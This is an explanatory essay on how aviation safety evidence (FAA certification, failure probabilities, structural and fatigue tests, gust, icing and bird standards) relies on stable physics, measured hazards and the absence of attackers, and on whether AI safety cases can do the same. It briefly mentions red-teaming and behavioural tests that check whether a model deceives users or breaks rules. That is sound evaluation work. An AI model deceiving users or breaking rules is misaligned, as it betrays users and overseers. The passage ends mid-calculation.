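# What aviation safety evidence assumes about physics, nature and attackers, and whether AI safety evidence can do without it

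## What counts as evidence that an airliner is safe?

An airliner may carry paying passengers only after a government regulator has approved its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this by issuing a type certificate, which covers a design rather than an individual aircraft. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides type certification into five phases. The maker bears the burden of proof throughout. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the applicant to show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify that it has complied.

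The FAA then examines the drawings, test reports and computations to decide whether the design meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with equivalent safety elsewhere. It also decides whether any feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, and can refuse a design on that ground even if it satisfies every written rule. When a maker introduces a novel feature that existing standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, meant to reach the same level of safety.

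### Four means of compliance

Regulators use the term "means of compliance" for the kind of evidence a manufacturer offers to show that a requirement is met. The FAA's draft circular *Means of Compliance Considerations* lists ground test, flight test, analysis and similarity, and allows others.

In a landing gear drop test, one kind of ground test, engineers drop the gear from a set height and measure how it absorbs the impact. Flight tests cover behaviour that can only be observed in the air, such as how the aircraft responds in a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Analysis ranges from textbook formulas to computer simulation. A common example is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from a bad outcome, such as the loss of all braking, and works backwards to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. A manufacturer that relies on similarity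 argues that a piece of equipment is so like one already flying on another aircraft type that the older one's service record counts as evidence for the new one.

All but the simplest requirements usually need several of these together, and the order matters. *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), from ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, states that before official flight tests the applicant must show that the structure meets its requirements, that the necessary ground tests are complete, and that the aircraft conforms to the design on paper. Without the conformity check, a successful flight might be evidence about an aircraft that differs from that design.

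Similarity may have the worst record of the four, and it is the one the FAA warns about at length. Service history has shown that data approved for one design do not always fit the next. The agency's examples include rerouted flight controls, engine control software, and the calibration of gust locks, which hold the control surfaces still on a parked aircraft. It warns that such mistakes may be catastrophic. The FAA is also wary of analysis. It approves the data but never the technique, so a manufacturer cannot defend a result by citing the method's reputation.

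### How bad, and how often

Under the FAA's general scheme for aircraft systems (hydraulics, flight computers, warning lights and so on), the worse a failure would be, the less often it may happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule in force since 26 September 2024, states the permitted frequencies in words. The numbers come from FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which a maker may follow or replace with another method that the agency accepts.

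The scheme grades failure conditions by the harm to the aircraft and to people. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. The table omits the lowest class, "no safety effect", for which the FAA sets no limit.

| Severity | Effect | Permitted likelihood | Meaning in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less, but above 10⁻⁵ |
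| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew; possibly injuries | Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible several times across a number of them | About 10⁻⁵ or less, but above 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | Possible a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less, but above 10⁻⁹ |
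| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average probability of a failure condition per flight hour is the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.1 times, which is roughly what "not expected to occur" means in practice.

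The figure of one in a billion has a humbler origin than its precision suggests. The FAA traces it to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated, roughly, that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that a design has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance equally among them:

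10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of one hundred was an assumption, made because adding up every hazard was impractical. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because airliners have been acceptably safe in service under them and the other safety practices used alongside them. Even if a maker calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹, the FAA does not accept that a condition is extremely improbable when relevant experience indicates that it can happen.

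An airliner must be designed so that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely, and this rule applies before any calculation. The maker must assume that any one component can fail on any flight and design the aircraft to survive it. A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say would not occur, but the FAA does not let applicants use probabilities to argue for that exception.

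A catastrophe must therefore take at least two failures, and the very small numbers come from multiplying. The FAA works through a case in which one of the two is latent, meaning that nobody notices it when it happens. If the chance that the latent failure is present is 1 in 1,000, and the remaining failure occurs at 1 in a million per flight hour, the combination comes to 1 in a billion. (Earlier rules, as the FAA conceded when it changed them, did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft that already had a latent failure one step from disaster.)

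The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If whatever breaks the second part also breaks the first, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a thousand times worse, and the calculation would not show this. Engineers call such a shared source of failure a common cause. Examples include leaking fluid, a local fire, a lost power supply or the same maintenance error on both parts. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and the prohibition applies to it.

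### From the tested case to the untested one

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. No test programme comes close to that, so engineers have to infer the figure from limited observations. The same is true of simpler requirements, such as the strength of wings and fuselages. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) accepts that proving strength by test alone is impractical in most cases. Most of the proof is analysis, and the tests mainly check it. When measurements and predictions disagree, engineers have to find out why, even if the part held.

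How far a maker may rely on analysis instead of new tests depends on what has changed since the original tests. The FAA says the original tests may be enough for a heavier version of an existing aircraft if the maker thickens some parts and enlarges some fasteners to match, but keeps the materials and the general geometry. If the maker changes the spacing of the ribs inside the wing, and so has to rework the computer model extensively, new tests may be necessary.

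Certification extrapolates from every test result. A few aircraft fly a few hundred or thousand hours, at particular weights and in the weather of particular days, and on that basis the FAA approves a design that airlines will fly for decades. This inference depends on preconditions, which must be true of the world for the evidence to support the conclusion, whether or not anybody has written them down.

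Many of these assumptions are written down. The FAA applies the term "extremely improbable" to aircraft that the maker builds to the approved design and that airlines fly and maintain by approved procedures. It also tells applicants to identify and justify their assumptions, such as those about failure rates, methods of detection and the independence of faults. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, had pressed for this. According to the FAA, the board recommended that certification engineers get written guidance and training on checking assumptions in designs that use new technology.

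Three preconditions bear most directly on a comparison with AI:

- **Stable physics.** The metal in the test wing obeys the same laws as the metal in a wing with twenty years of service. Parts wear and crack, but under laws that the engineers already use. The FAA's list of assumptions to justify does not include this one, and it would be odd if it did.
- **Measured natural hazards.** Gusts, icing, lightning and birds come from outside the aircraft, and nobody can prevent them. But people have recorded many of them for long enough to attach frequencies, which the FAA publishes for use in calculations, and a storm does not get worse because a maker has strengthened the wing.
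- **No adaptive attacker.** An adaptive attacker studies a design and changes the attack in response. The FAA defines an "external event" so as to leave out sabotage and similar intentional acts. One in a billion is thus a probability for a world in which nobody is trying to bring the aircraft down.

The third assumption is the only one of the three that everyone knows is false. Aviation leaves attackers out of this calculation and handles them by other means.

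### What AI developers offer

Here, an AI model means a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on huge quantities of examples, or scores its attempts at tasks, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the results. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line. A prompt is the text or other input that a person or program gives the finished model. A safeguard is anything the developer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter on its answers, or staff who watch for misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

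The AI models at issue are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth alone makes them harder to test than landing gear, which has one job.

Developers offer three main kinds of test result. Capability tests measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network. In attack tests, often called red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the safeguards. Behavioural tests put the model in a situation where it could deceive its users or break a rule, and record what it does. A safety case combines these results into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the standard definition from older industries, in which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". It also describes the case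 as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

A safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough, whereas an applicant for a type certificate has to show compliance with requirements the regulator has set. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. They also note that critics think safety cases can create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work.

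Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced model with an objective like those used in aviation, which is to keep the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of a risk identification report, expert advice on which capabilities would be dangerous, capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of later improvements. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound. However, none of this evidence is a failure rate, and it is hard to see what could be multiplied to get 10⁻⁷.

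The scope of the safety case includes preconditions. The case has a buffer for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a stated amount of further training. Beyond that buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. Similarly, the FAA asks a manufacturer that cannot validate a critical assumption to make the analysis or design more conservative, or to show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty.

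Margins of this kind work when somebody can say roughly how wrong the assumption might be. If a failure rate could be off by a factor of three, the maker can build in a margin of three. But when a maker cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA refuses to accept the product of their probabilities, rather than asking for a larger margin, and the maker has to find another argument or another design. Aviation therefore responds to a doubtful precondition either by adding margin or by rejecting the evidence that depends on it. Which response suits AI depends on the precondition and on what people have measured about it.

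## Why can a few tests speak for a whole fleet?

Engineers show that an airliner's wing is strong enough by calculating the loads on it, adding a margin, and loading one complete wing until it breaks or nearly does. They then rely on the result for every wing built to the same drawings. At each step they assume that metal and air will behave in service as they did in the test.

### One wing for all of them

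Engineers first calculate the forces on the wing in turns, pull-ups, landings and gusts, at many combinations of weight, speed and altitude. The limit load for each part of the structure is the largest load they expect it to bear in service. US rules require airliners to withstand manoeuvre loads of at least 2.5 times the load in level flight, so the wings of a 100-tonne aircraft have to carry 250 tonnes. The wings may bend a long way under that load, but they must spring back without harmful distortion.

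The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5, or 375 tonnes in this example. The wing has to hold it for three seconds, even if the test leaves it unfit to fly. The FAA counts such margins among the techniques of fail-safe design and describes them as an allowance for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions. One factor can cover a higher load than predicted, a thin spot in a panel and a small error in the computer model, because all of these bring the wing closer to breaking in the same way.

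For the static test, the maker fixes a complete airframe in a rig and pulls the wings upwards with hydraulic jacks, while gauges measure how far each part stretches. When Boeing tested the 777 this way in 1995, the wings broke at about 1.54 times limit load. The Airbus A380's wing broke at about 1.45 times limit load in 2006, slightly short of the requirement. Airbus added some reinforcement and used the measurements to correct its model, and regulators accepted the corrected analysis without requiring a second test to failure. The case for the reinforced wing therefore assumes that a model matched to one real failure is also accurate for a slightly stronger wing of the same materials.

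Production wings differ slightly from the test wing because the strength of an alloy varies from batch to batch. Makers therefore break many small samples of each material and assume a low strength when they design the wing. For a part whose loss would bring down the whole structure, US rules call for a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. The static test covers only one wing, but it is backed by tests on many samples of the metal. Inspectors still have to check that the factory follows the drawings, but they can assume that every wing obeys the same laws of elasticity, whereas the abilities of an AI model can change with the prompt.

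### Scale models and test points

Engineers need to know the air forces long before there is an aircraft to measure, and they get many of them from small models in wind tunnels. Two ratios make this possible. The Reynolds number compares the momentum of the moving air with its viscosity, or stickiness, and the Mach number compares the speed of the flow with the speed of sound:

Re = ρVL/μ and M = V/a

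Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L a length such as the distance from the front of the wing to the back, μ the viscosity and a the speed of sound. Suppose that engineers rewrite the equations of air flow so that lengths are multiples of L and speeds are multiples of V. Size, speed, density and viscosity then no longer appear separately, but only in these ratios (along with a few properties of air that barely differ between the tunnel and the sky). A model of the same shape, at the same angle to the air and with the same two numbers, therefore has the same pattern of flow around it as the aircraft. Engineers measure the model's lift coefficient, C, and calculate the lift of the real wing, whose area is S:

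lift = C × ½ρV²S

It is hard to match the Mach number and the Reynolds number at the same time. A wing six metres from front to back, cruising at Mach 0.85 at 11 kilometres, has a Reynolds number of about 39 million. A one-twentieth-scale model at the same Mach number in sea-level air reaches only about 6 million. Some wind tunnels reach higher Reynolds numbers by using cold, pressurised nitrogen, which is denser and less viscous. In other tunnels, engineers test at the lower number and correct the result, but the correction can be wrong. In the 1960s, the shock wave over the wing of the Lockheed C-141, a military transport, sat further back in flight than in the wind tunnel, which changed the loads on the wing.

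Flight tests leave another kind of gap, because an airliner can fly at countless combinations of speed, height, weight and balance, and test pilots try only a small fraction of them. Engineers can infer how the aircraft will behave between the tested points as long as its response changes smoothly. If it handles well at 250 and 270 knots, with everything else the same, they expect it to handle well at 260.

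Engineers also know where to expect surprises. Near the stall, a wing loses lift abruptly. At high speed, airflow can amplify a wing's vibration until the wing breaks, which is called flutter. Test pilots approach these conditions deliberately. For flutter, they raise the speed in steps and measure how quickly a vibration dies away, but they go no faster than the aircraft's maximum dive speed. US rules require the aircraft to be free from flutter at speeds up to 15% higher, so the manufacturer uses analysis to cover the speeds that aren't flown.

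Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a margin makes sense only if the system behaves continuously and there is an identifiable stress to exceed. Software normally meets neither condition. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that works for the inputs 250 and 270 may crash at 260, and there is no obvious equivalent to pulling on a physical part 50% harder. They consider what programmers call stress testing useful for finding bugs but a poor way to measure dependability.

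### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

A wing's strength is a fact about what happens at a given load, while "less than once in a billion hours" is a claim about frequency. Even for hardware, direct testing cannot come close to verifying a rate that low.

Suppose that failures arrive at a constant average rate, λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

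e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

The test would take about three billion flight hours, or 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years, and one failure in that time would invalidate the result.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines the obvious ways to shorten software testing, such as running many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is still 114 years.

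Another shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly debugging reduces failures. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

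The most promising idea was to copy what works for hardware by having three teams write separate versions of a program. The system then uses the output that the majority agree on. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

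John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Testing could not rule out shared failures in a very reliable system either. If they occurred once every ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

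Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, should give it even odds of lasting another thousand. Likewise, a billion failure-free hours would justify even odds of a billion more. Greater confidence requires prior evidence, and a development method's good track record does not supply enough of it. By their formula, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time.

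There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month, and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but does not expect this to be practical everywhere. Flight control computers take ten or more inputs a second, so testing at the rate Butler and Finelli assume would be no faster than real use.

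### What fills the gap

Assuming a constant failure rate lets engineers test many physical parts briefly instead of one part for a long time. If a valve is no more likely to fail in its thousandth hour than in its first, running 100 valves for 3,000 hours each is as informative as running one for 300,000. The test takes about four months, and if no valve fails, it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. The assumption is reasonable only in the middle of a part's life, after manufacturing flaws have shown up and before wear sets in, which is one reason makers set life limits on parts.

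Redundancy can make a system failure very unlikely even when each part's failure is only moderately unlikely, because the probabilities multiply as long as the failures have no common cause. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, mention an airliner with four separate generator control units, all installed close together in its belly, below a galley sink. The sink overflowed and ruined all four.

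Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to assume physical faults occur independently in units that engineers have separated, shielded and given their own power supplies. They reject that assumption for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Two computers running the same faulty program can fail at the same moment, however far apart they are.

Aviation relies on development assurance for such errors. This is the FAA's term for the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the maker has found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. McCormick and colleagues explain that for software, this work includes testing against every requirement and checking how much of the code those tests exercise. Development assurance does not produce a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the software standard, whose drafters looked for a way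 to estimate the probability of remaining errors but found none they could trust enough.

Littlewood and Strigini complain that aviation demands a very low probability of failure, cannot show that a design achieves it, and certifies the aircraft by some other, insufficient method. Their complaint is fair, and the FAA still relies on development assurance for complex systems. The calculated one-in-a-billion failure probability mainly covers parts that break and leaves out design errors.

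### The Comet

Stable physical laws are of limited use to engineers who do not know them well enough. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with BOAC in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one Comet broke up in the air near Elba, and on 8 April another crashed near Naples. By then BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin more thoroughly than the rules required, according to the court of inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955). The plane cruised above 35,000 feet, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of about 8¼ pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual. The court called this working pressure P. British rules set a design pressure of 2P, at which the material could reach its ultimate strength. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½P and tested it to 2P.

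The company believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail in service from fatigue, which is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each far too small to break the metal by itself. The British airworthiness board and other experts agreed.

By mid-1953 specialists had begun to doubt this, and de Havilland ran a fatigue test, repeatedly applying the working pressure to a 26-foot section of the front cabin. The section withstood 18,000 cycles before the skin failed at the corner of a window. When the test began, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

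But engineers had already used that section for strength tests, loading it about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P and 2,000 times to slightly more than P. The highest pressures permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal compressed those spots, and this compression cancelled part of the tension in every later cycle. The strength tests had therefore made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft it represented.

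The Comet was intended to last 10,000 flights. The one that broke up near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one that crashed near Naples about 900. Investigators then took another Comet out of service, put its fuselage in a water tank, and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate repeated flights. Water compresses much less than air, as the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains, so a burst would be less violent. The fuselage failed, again at the corner of a window, after 1,230 real flights and 1,830 simulated ones, by the count in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

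The court found that fatigue of the pressure cabin had destroyed the Elba aircraft. The minister told Parliament that the court could not say for certain what had destroyed the Naples aircraft, because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 February 1955*, 1955).

The fatigue specimen lasted 14 times as long as the Elba aircraft. Some of that difference may be because cabins of the same design vary in fatigue strength. Regulators had proposed raising the test pressure in 1953 to allow for this variation, but a large pressure margin mostly protected against failures other than fatigue.

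The metal itself had behaved consistently. Engineers have since applied a 1963 crack-growth law to data from the 1950s and calculated a life of 1,272 flights for the Elba aircraft. That is close to its actual life, but the law's constants came from the same data, so the match is not much of a test. Still, engineers could later work out how the cracks grew, and the lesson carried over to other airliners. Makers now generally test strength on one airframe and fatigue on another.

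### Downer's rival account

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks aviation owes its safety far more to learning of this sort than to tests and models. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) points out that a test is informative only if it resembles service in every way that matters, and that nobody can be sure of having listed all those ways. This uncertainty is harmless in most engineering, but it should defeat a one-in-a-billion claim, because even a marginal doubt about the test is far larger than the probability in question. His *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines", in which engineers have to anticipate events ten times as obscure for every further nine of reliability.

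The calculations should therefore fail, but airliners have mostly been about as reliable as predicted. Downer argues that this is because regulators in practice judge a new aircraft by how its predecessors performed, rather than deriving its reliability from tests. Once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they assume the new type will be about as reliable as the old one.

This works because aircraft makers have refined the same basic design for almost seventy years and have investigated its failures at great expense. They waited a long time to adopt even very profitable innovations. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls (in which computers relay the pilot's commands) had been in military aircraft for decades before makers used them in airliners. In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer argues that other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, have no comparable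 way to get around the limits of tests and models.

The account is strong because it explains what the calculations leave out. If development assurance yields no failure rate and the service record is still good, something else must be keeping design errors rare. Slow change combined with careful investigation is a plausible candidate. McCormick and colleagues, most of them NASA engineers, largely agree. They credit much of aviation's success to lessons from experience and warn that too much novelty can undermine the present basis of safety.

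Some of Downer's evidence gives his argument only weak support. His main contrasting case is Concorde, which differed from the standard design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. He concludes that it was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. That may be right, but one crash in that many flights is compatible with any true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in two million.

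Composites are also awkward for Downer's theory. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges their research but replies that it only shows how conservative the industry is. If a change that engineers call radical still counts as stability, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

Service experience also has a statistical limit. It can confirm the total rate of catastrophic system failures, as Downer says, but not the rate for each failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft logs about 3 million hours a year. Ten years without a catastrophic system failure would support 95% confidence that the total rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is the combined allowance for the hundred catastrophic failure conditions that British regulators assumed. Confirming the 10⁻⁹ per hour allowed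 for a single condition would take the same fleet a thousand years.

For the wing, Downer is partly right. US rules let a maker rely on structural analysis alone only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, so confidence in the analysis does come from experience with older wings. But the static test can contradict that experience, as it did for the A380, and nobody needed years of airline service to learn the load at which the 777's wing would break. No test rig can show how often something nobody thought of will weaken a wing in service. Downer's account is better on that question, which is a problem for any industry that replaces its products every few months, as AI developers do.

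His account still depends on stable physics. An older aircraft's record is relevant to a new one only because the same alloy, under the same loads, cracks in the same way. Even then, the record covers only the ages that aircraft have already reached. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its upper fuselage in flight in 1988. The 737 had been in service for two decades, but this one had made nearly 90,000 flights, and very few others had made as many.

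## How does aviation put numbers on weather, birds and lightning?

The load on a wing often comes from the weather. Engineers cannot test a design against all the weather it will meet, so they record the weather for long enough to learn how often each severity occurs. They then fit a curve to the records and choose a standard severe case that every new design must survive.

### From a jolt to a design gust

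The first US gust rule, in 1934, treated a gust as a sharp-edged region of rising air and ignored the aircraft's movement. This overstates the load, especially for a light aircraft with large wings, which begins to rise with the air before it is fully inside the gust. By 1941, the official model had the gust build up steadily over a distance. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA, then collected many readings of airspeed and acceleration from aircraft in flight, and replaced this model with one in which the gust rose and fell smoothly.

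Instruments on board record the jolt, so engineers have to work backwards to the gust. Rising air makes the wing meet the flow at a steeper angle, which adds lift. In the standard simplified formula, a gust of speed U adds a load, in multiples of the aircraft's weight, of

Δn = KρUVa ÷ 2w

Here ρ is the density of air at sea level, V the airspeed, a the rate at which lift grows with the angle, and w the aircraft's weight per square metre of wing. K is a correction factor below 1, mainly for the aircraft's own movement. Suppose an aircraft flies at 150 metres per second with w = 6,000 newtons per square metre, a = 5 and K = 0.8. A jolt equal to half its weight then implies a gust of about 8 metres per second, or 27 feet per second. The calculation puts records from very different aircraft on one scale.

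The next step is to count. Strong gusts are rarer than weak ones, and the frequency falls roughly exponentially as the speed rises. To take invented numbers, suppose that aircraft meet gusts above 20 feet per second once in 70 hours and gusts above 30 once in 700. If every further 10 feet per second makes a gust ten times rarer, they should meet one above 50 once in 70,000 hours. (AI researchers have used similar curves to forecast rare failures of their models.)

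The US design gust is also actually based on a gust met once in 70,000 flight hours, according to the FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying a total of 3 million hours a year would meet such gusts about 43 times a year, so engineers can quickly check the figure against experience. They cannot do this for the rate of one in a billion that aviation uses elsewhere.

The current rule, eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, describes the gust by a "one-minus-cosine" curve:

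U(s) = ½U_ds × (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H

The distance the aircraft has flown into the gust is s. The gust speed rises from zero at the edge to its peak, U_ds, at s = H, the gradient distance, and falls back to zero at s = 2H.

A manufacturer has to try enough gradient distances between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst one for each part of the structure. The FAA has accepted 10 to 20 distances in the past. An airliner cruising at 780 feet per second crosses the shortest of these gusts in less than a tenth of a second and the longest in about 0.9 seconds. A flexible wing bends up and down at a natural frequency, and a gust that pushes in time with that motion does the most harm. The tail may have a different natural frequency, so the worst gust length for the wing may be mild for the tail.

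The peak speed also depends on the gust's length and on altitude:

U_ds = U_ref × F_g × (H/350)^(1/6)

The sixth root gives a 30-foot gust about two-thirds of the peak speed of a 350-foot one. The reference speed, U_ref, is 56 feet per second at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and 20.86 at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which allow for thinner air higher up, so a reference speed of about 34 feet per second at 35,000 feet means the air is moving at about 61. F_g reduces the gust at low altitudes, where an airliner spends little time. The rule halves the reference speeds at the aircraft's design dive speed, which pilots should almost never reach.

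A second requirement covers long stretches of rough air, where repeated gusts can set the structure swinging. For engine mounts, the maker must also consider a vertical and a sideways gust together. The FAA scales both down so that the pair is about as rare as a single design gust. It based this scaling partly on severe gusts that an instrumented research aircraft recorded. The resulting loads are all limit loads, so the structure must bear 1.5 times as much without breaking.

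### Ice, lightning and birds

Cloud droplets can stay liquid well below freezing and turn to ice when they hit a wing. Appendix C of Part 25, the US design rules for airliners, gives the amount of liquid water a manufacturer must assume at each temperature and droplet size. Its figures come largely from research flights in the 1940s. One set of charts covers layered cloud, with a standard width of 17.4 nautical miles and typical droplets of 15 to 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The other covers heaped cloud, which is narrower but much wetter, with droplets of up to 50 microns. Appendix O, which the FAA added in 2014, covers freezing drizzle and freezing rain, whose largest drops measure more than 100 microns.

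The industry's standard lightning test current peaks at 200,000 amperes, which only a small share of natural strikes exceed. Airliners are hit often enough that designers assume a strike. The main worry with electronics is that one strike can send surges into several computers at once, in which case a spare doesn't help. The FAA therefore lists lightning and birds among the "particular risks" that a manufacturer must study individually to find out whether a single event could defeat several safeguards.

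The standard bird for most of the airframe weighs four pounds, and the one for the tail weighs eight. An airliner must be able to land safely after hitting either at its design cruising speed. Engine makers fire dead birds from a gas cannon into a running engine. One large bird may stop the engine, but must not make it burst or burn dangerously. After several medium-sized birds, the engine must keep producing most of its thrust.

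Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) examines how well these tests represent real strikes. Engineers have disagreed about how many birds to fire, how heavy they should be, how fast they should travel and where they should hit. Some would prefer artificial birds because gelatine blocks can be made identical, while real carcasses vary. But a test may give consistent results because it leaves out variation that matters in the air. This is an example of Downer's general doubt about tests, and repeating the same test cannot resolve it.

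That is true of the test alone, but engines in service also hit birds regularly, and investigators can often identify the species from feathers or DNA. US wildlife strike reports number well over 15,000 a year. These records are good evidence about single birds of common sizes but much weaker evidence about flocks of heavy birds.

In January 2009, Canada geese weighing about eight pounds each went into both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the pilots landed the Airbus on the Hudson River. The large-bird test for that engine type had used one four-pound bird. The engine failures were also far from independent, since the same flock struck both engines. North America's population of resident geese had multiplied over the preceding decades, so the hazard had grown after engineers set the standard. In 2023 the FAA added a test in which the bird goes into the engine's core under climb conditions.

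### The accepted probabilities

An analyst who wants to combine bad weather with a failed part needs a frequency for the weather. The FAA publishes a list of values that makers may use without further justification. Some of its entries are:

| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing within Appendix C | 1 |
| Large-drop icing (Appendix O) | 10⁻² per flight hour |
| Limit design gust or turbulence | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
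| Crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² per flight in older guidance; 3 × 10⁻³ in a later Dutch study |
| Icing worse than the aircraft's approval covers | No accepted standard data |
| Air colder than −70 °C | No accepted standard data |

Ordinary icing is given a probability of 1, so a maker gets no credit for the chance of clear skies and must assume that every failure of the de-icing system happens in ice. For conditions without accepted data, the maker must also use 1 or justify a lower figure.

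Even the accepted figures can be rough. For crosswinds, the older and newer values differ by a factor of about three. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the list gives one in 100 flights from earlier observation and four in a million from the Dutch study, a 2,500-fold difference. The earlier figure may have been deliberately cautious, but the product of such figures can be no more reliable than the least reliable of them.

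### When the storm also breaks the system

Suppose an airliner has a system that senses gusts and moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips, to relieve the load on the wing. The system is out of action for one flight hour in 10,000. The aircraft meets a limit gust at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the wing in this invented example would break if that happened while the system was out. If the two events are independent, the rate of breakage is

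10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which meets the target for a catastrophe.

The correct first factor, though, is the chance that the system is out *when the gust arrives*. Imagine that all limit gusts occur in violent storms, which take up one flight hour in 2,000, and that shaking or lightning puts the system out of action for a tenth of the time spent in them. The rate is then

10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

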